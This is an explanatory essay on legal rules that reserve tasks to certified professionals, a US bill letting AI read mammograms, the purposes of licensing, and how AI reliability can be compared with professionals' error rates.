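# Reliability standards for AI in tasks that certified professionals must perform personally

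## Tasks that only a certified person may do

Licensing laws reserve certain kinds of work for people who have trained for it, passed an examination and agreed to be disciplined by a licensing body. In the United States, a certified physician must interpret a mammogram, a breast X-ray used to look for cancer. Engineers put a personal seal on structural plans, and lawyers sign the papers they file in court. Comparable rules govern prescribing, auditing and flying an airliner. Professionals who break these rules can lose their licence, and people who never had a licence can be committing an offence.

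Legislatures wrote most of these rules when the only alternative to a certified person was an uncertified person. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, computer programs that learn from examples how to do a task, can now read medical images, draft legal briefs and propose treatments. Professionals already use them as aids. Autonomous use, in which the system's output takes effect without a professional first reviewing the case, raises harder questions. Discussions of it tend to become confused early because "a professional has to do it" can mean any of four different things.

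### Four requirements that people confuse

A reserved task is a task that the law allows only holders of a particular licence or certificate to do. Reserving a task determines who is eligible to do it, but not how much of the work that person must do themselves rather than leave to assistants or instruments.

Under a personal-performance rule, the certified person must do the task, or at least its deciding step, and may not delegate it. A non-delegable duty allows its holder to use helpers, but the holder stays legally answerable for the result. A sign-off is a certified person's approval of work that someone or something else has done.

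Each of these rules affects the use of an AI system at a different point. Reservation excludes the system because software holds no licence. A personal-performance rule bars it from making the decision, even when a licensed person supervises it. A sign-off requirement lets the system do all of the work, but a human must approve the result before it is used. A non-delegable duty does not exclude the system and only determines who pays damages or faces discipline when it errs. Proof that a program misses fewer cancers than radiologists do is therefore a reason to reconsider the reservation, but it does not establish who should be responsible for the cancers that the program misses.

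### Tax returns, court papers and engineering drawings

Tax law has an unusually clear example of a non-delegable duty, because no reserved task is involved. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), Robert Boyle, the executor of his mother's will, had hired a lawyer to handle the estate. Boyle handed over the records, asked several times about the tax return, and was told there was plenty of time. The lawyer's office had left the deadline off its calendar. The estate filed the return three months late, and the Internal Revenue Service charged it a penalty of $17,124.45. Boyle argued that relying on a lawyer was a reasonable excuse. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Congress had placed the burden of prompt filing "on the executor, not on some agent or employee of the executor."

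Nobody thought that Boyle should have prepared the return himself, and the Court called hiring a lawyer an exercise of ordinary prudence. Boyle was still responsible for the return being late. Later courts have applied this principle severely. *Boyle Strikes Again*, a post on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, describes an imprisoned man who owed penalties even though his lawyer had embezzled from him and never filed.

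In *Boyle*, the Court still accepted that a taxpayer who relies on mistaken legal advice, such as advice that no return is due, may well have an excuse, because most taxpayers cannot judge such advice, whereas anyone can check a date. The Court thought that what the law could fairly expect of people depended partly on whether they could recognize the error. Debates about AI should consider this too, because a person who answers for a machine's work may or may not be able to tell when it is wrong.

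Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, by contrast, a lawyer who signs a paper in a federal civil case certifies that he or she has inquired into its factual and legal basis. The Supreme Court's *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) concerned a lawyer, Ray LeFlore, who had signed papers accusing the other side of forgery. The trial judge found that the accusation had no basis in fact and that counsel had not investigated it properly. He imposed a $100,000 sanction and later split it between LeFlore and the law firm. The Supreme Court held that only the individual signer could be sanctioned. It reasoned that a lawyer who signs represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment", and that he cannot leave that judgment to a trusted subordinate or a partner.

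An associate may therefore write the entire brief, but the signer must personally judge that it is sound. This is a personal-performance rule, as defined above, and it applies only to the deciding step. The Court, however, called it a "personal, nondelegable responsibility", nearly the same words a lower court had used for the taxpayer's duty to file on time. Courts thus use "nondelegable" both for a task that an agent may do in full and for a judgement that no agent may make, and much of the confusion about AI and professional duties comes from this double use.

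The rules on who must make a judgment and who is held responsible for it can also change independently. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Pavelic*, saw no conflict in holding both the signer and the firm accountable. The 1993 amendments to Rule 11 adopted that position, making firms jointly responsible in ordinary cases while keeping the lawyer's own duty of inquiry.

Courts have readily applied the rule to AI. *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), by the tax practitioner Pramod Kumar Siva, reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned a lawyer who had used AI to draft a substantial part of a reply brief, had not verified the output and had then answered the court evasively. The judges declined to adopt a special rule for AI because the existing rules already required accuracy. Siva also argues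 from *Boyle* that checking citations is a ministerial act which a lawyer may not delegate to an AI. *Boyle* does not go that far, since a return filed on time would have satisfied the statute whether a person or a machine had tracked the deadline. The requirement that a human apply judgement comes from Rule 11.

Several states require an engineer who seals work to have had "responsible charge" of it, which demands a good deal more than approval. North Carolina forbids engineers to seal work that they did not direct through "direct control and personal supervision", according to the *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) from NCBELS, the state's licensing board for engineers and surveyors. The Nebraska Administrative Code's *Direct Supervision of Work* requires the engineer to examine and direct the work continuously as it develops, with the authority to change or reject it. The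 Alabama Administrative Code adds legal responsibility to the definition and requires the engineer to have exercised professional judgement in everything the plans contain. The National Society of Professional Engineers, in *Responsible Charge*, expects the engineer to be active "from conception to completion", but accepts that others may make engineering decisions under that engineer's direction.

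California's rule is looser, since the California Code of Regulations' *Responsible Charge* requires only that the engineer "makes or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions. If an AI system produced a complete structural design overnight and an engineer checked it thoroughly the next morning, the arrangement might well satisfy California's rule. It would fit badly with Nebraska's, because nobody directed the work as it developed. In *Navigating the AI revolution* (2025), the law firm Clark Hill advises designers that responsible charge means judgement, oversight and the ability to explain, and that rubber-stamping machine output falls short. This is the firm's interpretation of the duty, and its note cites no court ruling in support.

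### The German doctrine of services in person

German medical law makes these distinctions more explicit. *Persönliche Leistungserbringung* (2008) is guidance from the Bundesärztekammer (the German Medical Association) and the Kassenärztliche Bundesvereinigung (the national body of doctors in the statutory insurance system). It first separates services reserved for doctors from those that other professions may also provide, such as a midwife's help at a birth. It then divides the doctors' services into those a doctor must perform in person and those a doctor may delegate.

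A doctor must perform a service personally when its difficulty, its danger to the patient or the unpredictability of the patient's reactions calls for a doctor's own knowledge and experience. Such services include taking the medical history, examining the patient, making the diagnosis, deciding on treatment and carrying out the core of an operation. Sometimes the doctor may delegate only part of a procedure. A trained assistant may take an X-ray, but the doctor must evaluate the image. An assistant may also go through a questionnaire with the patient, provided that the doctor then checks the answers in conversation. The doctor must select, instruct and supervise anyone who performs a delegated task, and is liable to the patient for that person's mistakes. The *Vereinbarung über die Delegation ärztlicher Leistungen an nichtärztliches Personal* (2013), an agreement between the Kassenärztliche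 Bundesvereinigung and the GKV-Spitzenverband, the association of statutory health insurers, contains much the same list and the same duties for outpatient care.

Informing the patient about an operation is on the in-person list, but the 2008 guidance lets a doctor pass it to another suitably qualified doctor. The rule for that service therefore mostly serves to keep it among doctors. The law also reserves less for doctors than the guidance suggests. The legal scholar Erik Hahn, in *Ein Arzt ist ein Arzt ist ein Arzt*, points out that the federal code for physicians protects the title of doctor but does not reserve healing in general to people who hold it, since others may practise with a special permit. Particular statutes do reserve particular acts, such as prescribing prescription-only medicines. A German legislator who wanted to admit AI would therefore have to go through the law task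 by task.

The profession has asked legislators to move the other way. In May 2026 the German Medical Assembly voted 208 to 9 for a motion by Rubenbauer, Botzlar and colleagues (2026), *Ärztliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz von KI*. The motion, which has no legal force, calls for a law requiring a responsible doctor to check and release every AI decision with direct consequences for diagnosis or treatment. Such a sign-off is a weaker requirement than making the diagnosis in person. The motion also says that doctors should not be liable for malfunctions or systemic errors of the AI, although they are liable today for the mistakes of their human assistants. The assembly therefore wants doctors to make the final decision in each case without the full non-delegable duty that has usually come with that authority.

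### Three edits to the mammography law

The Mammography Quality Standards Act, which the US Congress passed in 1992, combines nearly all of these elements. The Food and Drug Administration's *Mammography Quality Standards Act* (2023), a rule updating the regulations under the Act, explains that it matters who reads the images because a mammogram is among the hardest X-ray images to interpret, and a missed cancer can mean late treatment and an avoidable death.

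As it stands in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, the Act requires a physician to interpret each mammogram, and that physician must hold a certificate from an approved board or programme and keep up continuing medical education. This is a reservation and a personal-performance rule in one clause. The clinic or hospital must also see to it that there is a written report "signed by the interpreting physician". Strictly speaking the signature is no sign-off, because the physician is vouching for a reading of his or her own. And the facility carries something close to a non-delegable duty: where someone interprets the images at another location, the facility that took them remains responsible for meeting the quality standards. (Facilities of the Department of Veterans Affairs fall outside the Act.)

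The U.S. House bill *H.R. 8526*, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced on 27 April 2026, would change this arrangement with three edits. It would add "a machine-learning or artificial intelligence system" alongside "physician" in the clause on interpretation. It would change "who" to "that" in the clause on training, so that the grammar fits a machine. It would also delete the words "signed by the interpreting physician".

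Under the bill, a facility could use a certified AI system to interpret mammograms without a physician, but an uncertified person still could not read them. The facility's responsibility would not change. The bill would also remove the signature requirement, including for human readers. PolicyRisk's *HR8526*, a summary on a bill-tracking site, describes this removal as applying only when a facility uses AI, but the bill's text has no such restriction.

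Under the bill, the AI system would have to satisfy the clauses on board certification and continuing medical education, which Congress wrote for people. Provisions that the bill leaves unchanged still direct the government to choose the boards that certify "physicians" and to set standards for the programmes that do so. They also still require facilities to list the qualifications of the physicians who read their images. It is unclear who could certify the AI system or what would count as continuing education for software. The bill sets no required level of accuracy and requires no trial. Each facility's quality programme would still have to ensure the "reliability, clarity, and accuracy of interpretation", but this general standard has no numerical threshold. State laws that restrict who may practise medicine would also remain.

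Schweikert's earlier bill on AI prescribing, H.R. 238, was more cautious. According to ABC News, in *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025), it would let an AI system prescribe only if the state authorised it and the FDA approved it. The mammography bill contains neither condition. PolicyRisk listed no cosponsors for it, and in June 2026 PolicySoup's tracking page, *H.R. 8526 (119th)*, showed it still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no activity on record. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

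### The case for autonomous use

Such a change is evidently easy to draft, but it needs a justification, which can be built from four premises. If all four hold for a given task, the law should let the AI system do that task within its approved scope of use, without a professional reviewing each case.

1. The rule exists to secure reliable work. This raises the question of whether reliability is the whole purpose, or whether the requirement of a person also protects something that an accurate machine could not supply.
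2. The AI is at least as reliable as the professional. Here one has to ask which professional, how anyone establishes the right answer, and whether a rare grave error should count for more than several small ones.
3. Someone can show this beforehand and keep it true. How much testing would be enough, and what would have to happen when the software changes, or the people it serves?
4. Someone answers for the errors that remain. If no professional looked at the case, who should that be?

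## What the personal requirement is for

The case for autonomous use starts from the premise that the law requires a certified person in order to secure reliable work. The U.S. Supreme Court has given reasons both to accept that premise and to doubt it. In *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), it upheld a medical licensing law because the state wanted doctors to have skill and learning that the community could trust. In *Hawker v. New York* (1898), it let New York bar a doctor from practice because of an old criminal conviction, writing that "character is as important a qualification as knowledge." The doctor had already served his sentence, and nobody had to prove that he treated patients badly.

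If *Hawker* is right, a machine could be as accurate as any doctor and still lack something that patients have a right to expect. One way to identify it is to ask, for each purpose that scholars and courts give for the personal requirement, whether anyone would still care about it if the work were certain to be correct.

### What professionals owe besides a right answer

The law professor Claudia Haupt gives the main legal account of these purposes in *Artificial Professional Advice* (2019). People consult professionals because they lack knowledge, and for the same reason they cannot easily tell good advice from bad. Haupt identifies four values that the law protects in this relationship: competence, trust, responsibility and ethics. States check competence through licensing before anyone may practise. Fiduciary duties protect the patient's trust by obliging the professional to act with care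 and loyalty in the patient's interest. A professional whose advice falls below the accepted standard has to pay for the harm it causes, and informed consent rules leave the final choice with the patient. Professional bodies enforce their own codes of ethics.

Loyalty and consent matter for reasons beyond accurate advice. A doctor who sells a patient's correct diagnosis to an employer wrongs the patient, and so does a surgeon who performs the right operation on someone who refused it. A company running a perfectly accurate AI system could do either.

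Even so, Haupt's account gives the first premise a good deal of support. She calls the reliability of advice "a central value" for the patient. In *Licensing Knowledge* (2019), she argues that competence is the best ground for licensing, and she rejects the character tests that *Hawker* allowed. State bars turn away few applicants for bad character, and the information they collect poorly predicts which lawyers will later face discipline. Haupt cites the legal scholar Deborah Rhode's conclusion that women seem to have been the only substantial group these tests kept out of the profession. Haupt would rather have disciplinary bodies enforce ethics rules against people already practising.

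That preference is hard to apply to AI, because software has no livelihood to lose. In *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, Haupt accepts that the threat of sanctions may make a professional follow the standard but is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. Regulators could discipline the programmers, but this would have less effect the more independently the system operates. She argues that discipline should depend first on competence. She therefore wants professionals to be competent in using AI and would require any system that gives advice without supervision to be licensed in advance. She would also hold professional AI to the ordinary fiduciary duties of a professional.

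Someone has to carry those duties. A duty of loyalty, for example, has to bind the company that sells a program, because the company may take commissions even though the program does not. CLEAR's *Licensing questions when AI provides "professional advice"*, a summary of an opinion piece for the regulators of licensed professions, describes a similar arrangement. The opinion piece opposes licensing the algorithm itself and proposes requiring the organisations that develop and deploy it to test its accuracy, provide human oversight, identify conflicts of interest, keep records and pay for foreseeable harm. These duties could replace much of what discipline does, but an injured patient would have no particular person who has to explain the mistake. Some patients would miss that even if they could learn more from the company's records.

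### Independence, legitimacy and skill

Haupt writes about professionals who serve a client, but some certified professionals mainly protect people other than the client. A company pays its auditor, while investors and lenders rely on the auditor's report. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who must stay wholly independent of the client. In much of continental Europe, a notary is a public official who draws up the deeds for house sales and similar transactions. The notary must remain neutral between buyer and seller, whichever pays the fee.

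Judges need legitimacy as well as independence. The losing side has to obey a judgment it may think is wrong, and it is more likely to accept the judgment if it recognises the judge's authority. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) points out that people may want a human to consider each case individually because the human has information that an algorithm lacks, for moral reasons, or because they see a human decision as more legitimate. Giving the algorithm better data would address only the first of these reasons.

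The personal requirement also maintains human skill. People who stop doing a task tend to get worse at it, and trainees need to do it to learn it. A service needs people who can still do the work if the machine fails or someone needs to check it. This purpose concerns the reliability of the whole service over decades, which a test of the machine's current accuracy cannot measure. It does not require a professional to handle every case, since regular practice on some cases could keep people competent.

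### Licensing as protection for incomes

On a more sceptical view, licensing exists partly because it keeps competitors out. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025) recorded when states and the federal government adopted licensing rules for more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. States were more likely to license an occupation, and did so earlier, if mistakes in it could seriously harm consumers, which fits the official rationale. But in nine large occupations, the chance that a state regulated the occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state association. Competition from immigrants also made regulation more likely. Carollo and colleagues conclude that public and private interests together shaped licensing.

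*Specialization and Regulation*, a study of the Progressive Era in the early twentieth century, puts more weight on the public interest. It traces licensing to the growth of specialised knowledge, which made it harder for customers to judge the quality of professional services. The two accounts are compatible because a trade association can lobby for a rule that customers also need.

Economists have tried to estimate whether licensing does more good than harm. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) compared occupations that some states license and others do not, such as dental assistants, who are licensed in Minnesota but not in Wisconsin. They estimated that licensing an occupation raises its wages by 15 percent and reduces its employment by 29 percent. Customers appear to value the additional training, since they are willing to pay enough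 extra to offset about 80 percent of the price increase. After counting this benefit, the study still found a net loss of about 12 percent of the total value that workers and customers get from the occupation.

This result does not carry over to medicine or law. Every state licenses doctors and lawyers, so there are no unlicensed states to compare, and Kleiner and Soltas say that their main findings are uninformative about these professions. When they extrapolated to occupations that every state licenses, they instead estimated that licensing raised customers' willingness to pay by 50 percent, enough to produce a net gain, though this estimate reaches far beyond their data.

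Evidence on whether licensed people do better work is mixed. In *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026) compared trips with licensed and unlicensed drivers in New York City and New Jersey, and studied the effects of deregulation in Houston. They found no consistent evidence that licensing improved passengers' ratings or drivers' behaviour on the road. But driving is a poor model for a task that takes ten years to learn. The Institute for Justice, which campaigns against licensing, summarises earlier research in a table, *Appendix C*. It lists a positive effect on quality for estate agents, no effect for teachers and mixed results for dentists.

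In medicine, the economic evidence mostly concerns access. Oh and Kleiner's *Does Universal Occupational Licensing Recognition Improve Patient Access?* found that when states began to accept medical licences from other states, the share of survey respondents with a personal doctor or other provider rose by 6 percentage points. The newly admitted doctors had already qualified elsewhere, so this finding is evidence against barriers between states more than against testing doctors. Conversable Economist's *Occupational Licensing* (2026), a blog post, notes that physicians per head grew by 0.8 percent a year in the United States between 2000 and 2022, compared with 1.5 percent across the wealthy countries of the OECD. According to the post, this is consistent with a profession that restricts its numbers to keep pay high, though many other things affect how many doctors a country has.

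Pasquale and Vaheesan argue in *The Uneasy Case Against Occupational Licensing (Part 1)* that the campaign against licensing undermines important social objectives and distracts from much bigger problems in the labour market. The legal scholar Rebecca Allensworth criticises the licensing boards. According to *Why Professional Licensing Doesn't Work*, a Vanderbilt Law School article about her book *The Licensing Racket*, she thinks goodwill among professionals is not enough to produce safe regulation. She encourages states to consider abolishing the boards and making the decisions themselves.

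Protecting professionals' incomes may explain why a rule exists, but it does not justify keeping the rule, so it does not belong on the list of things a reliable machine would fail to provide. However, if some licensing requirements serve mainly to limit the number of professionals, a licence is weaker evidence that its holder does the work well. Professionals who object to AI may also have a financial interest in the outcome, although their objections could still be correct.

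### Three cases with reliability held equal

Suppose that a machine notary never makes a mistake. It confirms who the parties are, explains the deed to them in terms they understand, and refuses to certify it if one of them is confused or under pressure. Requiring a human notary would then seem to add very little. Professional discipline would be unnecessary because there would be no misconduct to deter. The formality of a visit to the notary makes people think before they sign away a house, but a compulsory waiting period could do the same. Keeping the machine neutral would take more care, because a mortgage bank that owned it could use the information it collected about customers, but a public registry could run it instead, under the same duty of confidentiality that binds a notary. Some people would still prefer a human notary, and they could pay for one without the law requiring everyone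 else to do so.

A machine judge that always reached the decision the appeal court would reach is a harder case. *Judge AI* (2026) reports an experiment with a modest version of this idea, in which a large language model, an AI system that processes and writes text, decided cases that human judges had decided under nearly identical conditions. The model applied precedent competently and followed the law more accurately than the judges did.

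The law professor Eugene Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that people should in principle accept an AI judge if its opinions regularly beat those of human judges in writing competitions and it is secure against hacking. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) quotes him asking why anyone should "prefer judges who are proven to produce a worse work product." Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, objects that even if an AI system accurately predicted what a good judge would decide, its prediction would come from correlations among such things as patterns of syntax in legal texts. His objection matters only if the parties have a right to a decision that someone reached for legal reasons, rather than just to the correct decision.

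The stakes seem to affect which of these rights people think they have. Village Magazine reports that a participant in a discussion of AI in the courts contrasted a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with sending someone to prison or taking children into care. For the more serious decisions, the magazine reports a demand for a human decision "as a matter of principle", even if the machine were right. Human judges may give cases less individual attention than this demand assumes, since *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* finds that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. This finding is a reason to expect more of judges, but it does not show that a defendant has no claim to a human hearing.

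In this example, no appeal to human judges could succeed, because the machine already matches the appeal court. A right of appeal would be worth having only if the hearing itself had value, because a person listened to the parties, gave reasons and took responsibility for the order. In a contract dispute, both parties' consent to using the machine might make up for losing that hearing, but a defendant who faces prison is in no position to give that kind of consent. The machine also depends on the court it matches, so human judges would still have to develop the law, and they would need somewhere to learn how to judge.

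Finally, suppose an AI system detects false accounts exactly as often as human auditors do, and the audited company pays its vendor. Human auditors have the same conflict of interest, but an individual auditor who gives in to a client risks losing their licence. The vendor's staff may risk losing only a contract, and they could make the system flag fewer accounts through an update that nobody outside the firm examines.

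If the system is equally reliable even when clients apply pressure, the accounts are as accurate as before. But investors cannot see whether the vendor gave in, and even a correct audit report is of little use to them if they do not believe it. Changing who pays would help more than bringing back a human auditor. A regulator could choose the vendor, pay it from a levy on companies and approve every update. This would protect investors from the conflict of interest better than having a company pay its human auditor.

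### Which tasks are mainly about reliability

Requiring a professional to do a task personally serves mainly to ensure reliability when someone can check the answer against the facts, the patient or client does not need a relationship with whoever does the work, and nobody has to accept the result on that person's authority. Reading a screening image and checking a drug dose both meet these conditions. Confidentiality and consent still matter, but the clinic can secure them whether a professional or an AI reads the image. The same is largely true of certifying a routine deed, if a neutral body runs the AI, and of auditing, if the audited company no longer chooses and pays the vendor.

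The premise fails for sentencing a defendant or deciding who will bring up a child, because people reasonably want a person to be responsible for the decision. It also fails for helping a patient choose between treatments that carry different risks. The right choice depends partly on what the patient cares about, which may only become clear in conversation with someone the patient trusts. Many reserved tasks include both work where the premise holds and work where it fails. Renewing a prescription, for example, includes checking the dose and sometimes finding out whether the patient still wants the drug.

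Haupt's own theory raises a serious objection to this sorting. In *Licensing Knowledge*, Haupt argues that a profession's "knowledge community", not the market, determines what good advice is. If she is right, reliability has no meaning apart from the people who practise the profession. A biopsy can show whether a woman had cancer, but not how many healthy women a screening programme should call back to find one more cancer, or whether finding a very slow-growing tumour benefits the patient. Radiologists' views on these questions draw on their experience of reading images and learning what happened to the patients. If machines did all the reading, fewer people would have the experience to revise those views, and the standard used to test the machines could gradually become outdated. The case for treating image reading as a task for machines would then depend on people still doing it.

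This is a good argument against handing over a whole task permanently, but a much weaker one against autonomous use in some of the cases. Health authorities can set the acceptable rate of call-backs openly, with advice from doctors and patients, and hospitals can reserve enough images for human readers so that specialists can still be trained and the standard reviewed. Nobody can work out from first principles how many images that would take, but the objection gives no reason to think hospitals would have to reserve all of them.

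## What it means to be as reliable as a professional

The second premise is that the AI is at least as reliable as the professional. Testing this requires deciding which errors to count, which professional to compare the AI with, and how to establish the right answer. Different decisions can reverse the result without any change in the AI's or the professional's work.

### Missed cases and false alarms

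When a task has a yes-or-no answer, researchers usually report sensitivity and specificity. In breast screening, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the reader clears. *Screening mammography* gives both figures for 54,808 screenings in the Danish capital region in 2012 and 2013. The radiologists who did the first reading flagged 379 of the 578 cancers, a sensitivity of 65.6 percent, and cleared 97.1 percent of the women without cancer.

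Overall accuracy is a poor measure for rare conditions. The first readers were correct for 96.8 percent of all the women, but a program that cleared everyone without looking at an image would have been correct for 98.9 percent and found no cancers.

A reader can also increase sensitivity simply by raising more false alarms. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a Dutch study, the radiologists who referred more women for further tests tended to find more of the cancers. If a company reports that its AI finds more cancers than radiologists do, anyone judging that claim also needs to know how many healthy women the AI calls back.

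### Serious errors

Suppose that in 1,000 cases a professional makes 30 errors, one of them serious, meaning that it causes or could cause grave harm. An AI system makes 10 errors in the same cases, but three are serious. If all errors count equally, the AI is three times as good. If a serious error counts as much as 50 minor ones, the professional scores 79 (29 + 50) and the AI scores 157 (7 + 150), so the AI is about twice as bad. The scores are equal when a serious error counts as much as 11 minor ones.

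The right weight depends on how much worse one harm is than another, which no experiment can determine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the most serious rule violations four times the weight of the mildest. With that ratio, the AI in the example would do better, 19 to 33. They also left safety out of their overall reliability score, because a system that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1 percent would still have a good average.

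Minor errors usually outnumber major ones in real work. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* describes a review of 993 scans that trainee radiologists had reported on overnight. Consultants disagreed with 14.5 percent of the reports but found major discrepancies in only 1.8 percent. An AI system could halve the overall rate of disagreement while doubling the rate of major discrepancies.

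Some serious errors are also hard to notice. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much they would help or harm the patient. An error counted as severe only if all three gave it the most extreme rating. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions, such as leaving out a test the patient needed. A reviewer who only checks whether each recommendation is correct would miss nearly all of these omissions. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their strict automated grader often counted an action as omitted when the answer implied it, so the true share of omissions may be lower.

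### Being right every time

A language model can give different answers to the same question. If a system is right 95 percent of the time and each try is independent, it will be right five times in a row only 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). A patient who used it for five prescription renewals would have a 23 percent chance of at least one error.

Real errors, however, are not independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and each question was asked six times. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The paper calculates that they would answer all four variants correctly four times each, 16 right answers in all, an average of 85.8 percent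 of the time.

GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, did best on this stricter measure with 92.4 percent, compared with 97.8 percent on a single try. Its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. If they had been independent and evenly spread, it would have gotten all 16 answers right in only about 70 percent of the groups. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

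Running an AI system twice and comparing the answers can catch an error that occurs only some of the time, but not one that recurs every time, which needs a different remedy. A medical AI with an error of the second kind would fail every patient whose case triggered it.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, so their scores do not predict error rates at work. People working alone also made mistakes, answering the original question from each group correctly 90.8 percent of the time. The researchers did not ask anyone the same question repeatedly, but other research suggests that professionals are inconsistent too. According to *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, an earlier American study found that pathologists diagnosing moles and melanomas agreed with their own previous reading only 67 percent of the time.

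People and models also tended to fail on different questions. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. If that also holds for professional work, a test designed to catch professionals' usual mistakes could miss the ones an AI is most likely to make.

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) separately from their capability. They divided reliability into consistency, robustness to changes in wording or software, predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its success) and safety. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability, which rose only a little. The models handled technical faults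 well but were still prone to fail when someone reworded an instruction.

Consistency is not valuable by itself. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of its tries that succeed. The score is 0 for an agent that succeeds half the time and 1 for an agent that always succeeds or always fails.

Results from models released since then suggest that consistency can improve quickly. On the 16-answer measure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 83.4 percent and its successor 92.4 percent, while Anthropic's Claude Fable rose from 49.7 percent in version 5.1 to 73.7 percent in version 5.2. But these were short questions, and agents still do far worse on longer work. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) had agents work through simulated workdays in 60 occupations, attempting each task three times. The best agent completed 84.0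 percent of the tasks at least once and 50.0 percent all three times.

Agents had most of their difficulty in dealing with other people. They passed 92.8 percent of the technical checks, but only 61.3 percent of the checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a confidence. The professionals who did some of the same workdays scored about as badly on discretion as the average agent, although they were working at an unfamiliar company with a clock that ran at eight times normal speed. For lawyers and doctors, who have a duty of confidentiality, discretion is as much a part of reliability as giving correct answers.

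### Knowing when to hand a case over

An AI system used autonomously can escalate some cases, which means handing them to a human professional. It escalates well if it hands over most of the cases it would get wrong and few of those it would get right.

Two equally accurate systems can expose patients to different risks, depending on which cases they hand over. For example, two systems might each get 50 of 1,000 cases wrong if they decided them all, but each hands over 100. If the first hands over 45 of the cases it would get wrong, it makes 5 errors in the 900 it keeps. If the second picks at random, it makes about 45, so its patients are about nine times as likely to receive a wrong decision from it.

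To escalate well, a system needs some sign of which answers are doubtful. A system that reports 90 percent confidence in every case and is right in 90 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases to hand over. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while the models' ability to tell their successes from their failures had improved on only one of the two sets of tasks tested.

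Escalating too much also does harm. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared language models with physicians in deciding whether patients could look after themselves, should visit a clinic or needed other medical resources. The physicians rarely gave harmful advice or sent people for care they did not need. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. The study concerned sending patients to a clinic rather than handing their cases to a doctor, but both take up professionals' time that other patients need.

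### Which professional?

The law already accepts the work of the weakest licence holder, whose performance can be far below average. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 images, and their sensitivity ranged from 63 to 97 percent. The set contained far more cancers than ordinary screening does, so these figures may not apply to ordinary screening. But individual radiologists also varied widely in the Dutch screening programme, from 51.5 to 75.0 percent, with an overall sensitivity of 63.9 percent for single reading. An AI system with a sensitivity of 65 percent would do better than the weakest of the Dutch radiologists, about as well as the average and clearly worse than the best.

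Comparing an AI system with a minimally competent professional fits the logic of licensing, but that professional's performance is hard to measure. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* explains that cancer is so rare in screening that the figures for one physician are imprecise. A regulator would have to define the threshold rather than measure it, much as Britain's law on self-driving vehicles refers to a "careful and competent" driver. A more basic problem is that most patients would be worse off if a health service replaced all of its radiologists with a system that only matched the weakest of them.

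Requiring an AI to match the best professional would keep out systems that provide better care than most patients receive, since few patients are treated by the best. If an AI would take over work from a whole staff, the fairest comparison is with that staff's average performance, provided that the regulator also limits serious errors.

Professionals do not always work alone. In the Danish programme, two radiologists read each mammogram and the service then reached a consensus. The first readers had a sensitivity of 65.6 percent and the second readers 61.6 percent, but the consensus reached 72.0 percent. An AI system with a sensitivity of 68 percent would have outperformed both groups of readers, but replacing the whole process with it would have meant missing about 23 more cancers. It could still be an improvement in the United States, where one physician's reading is enough.

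Sometimes the alternative to the AI is no care. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37 percent of their cases, a higher rate than for any AI system they tested. This comparison is relevant to a patient who cannot get an appointment, but it does not support replacing a doctor who is available.

### How often professionals are wrong

Published human error rates depend heavily on how researchers count errors. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites an average error rate of 3 to 5 percent in day-to-day work and about 30 percent in retrospective studies. Hindsight makes errors easier to find. In one study the review describes, radiologists re-read the earlier mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They saw signs of cancer in 41 percent of the images when they did not know about the diagnosis and in 75 percent when they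 did.

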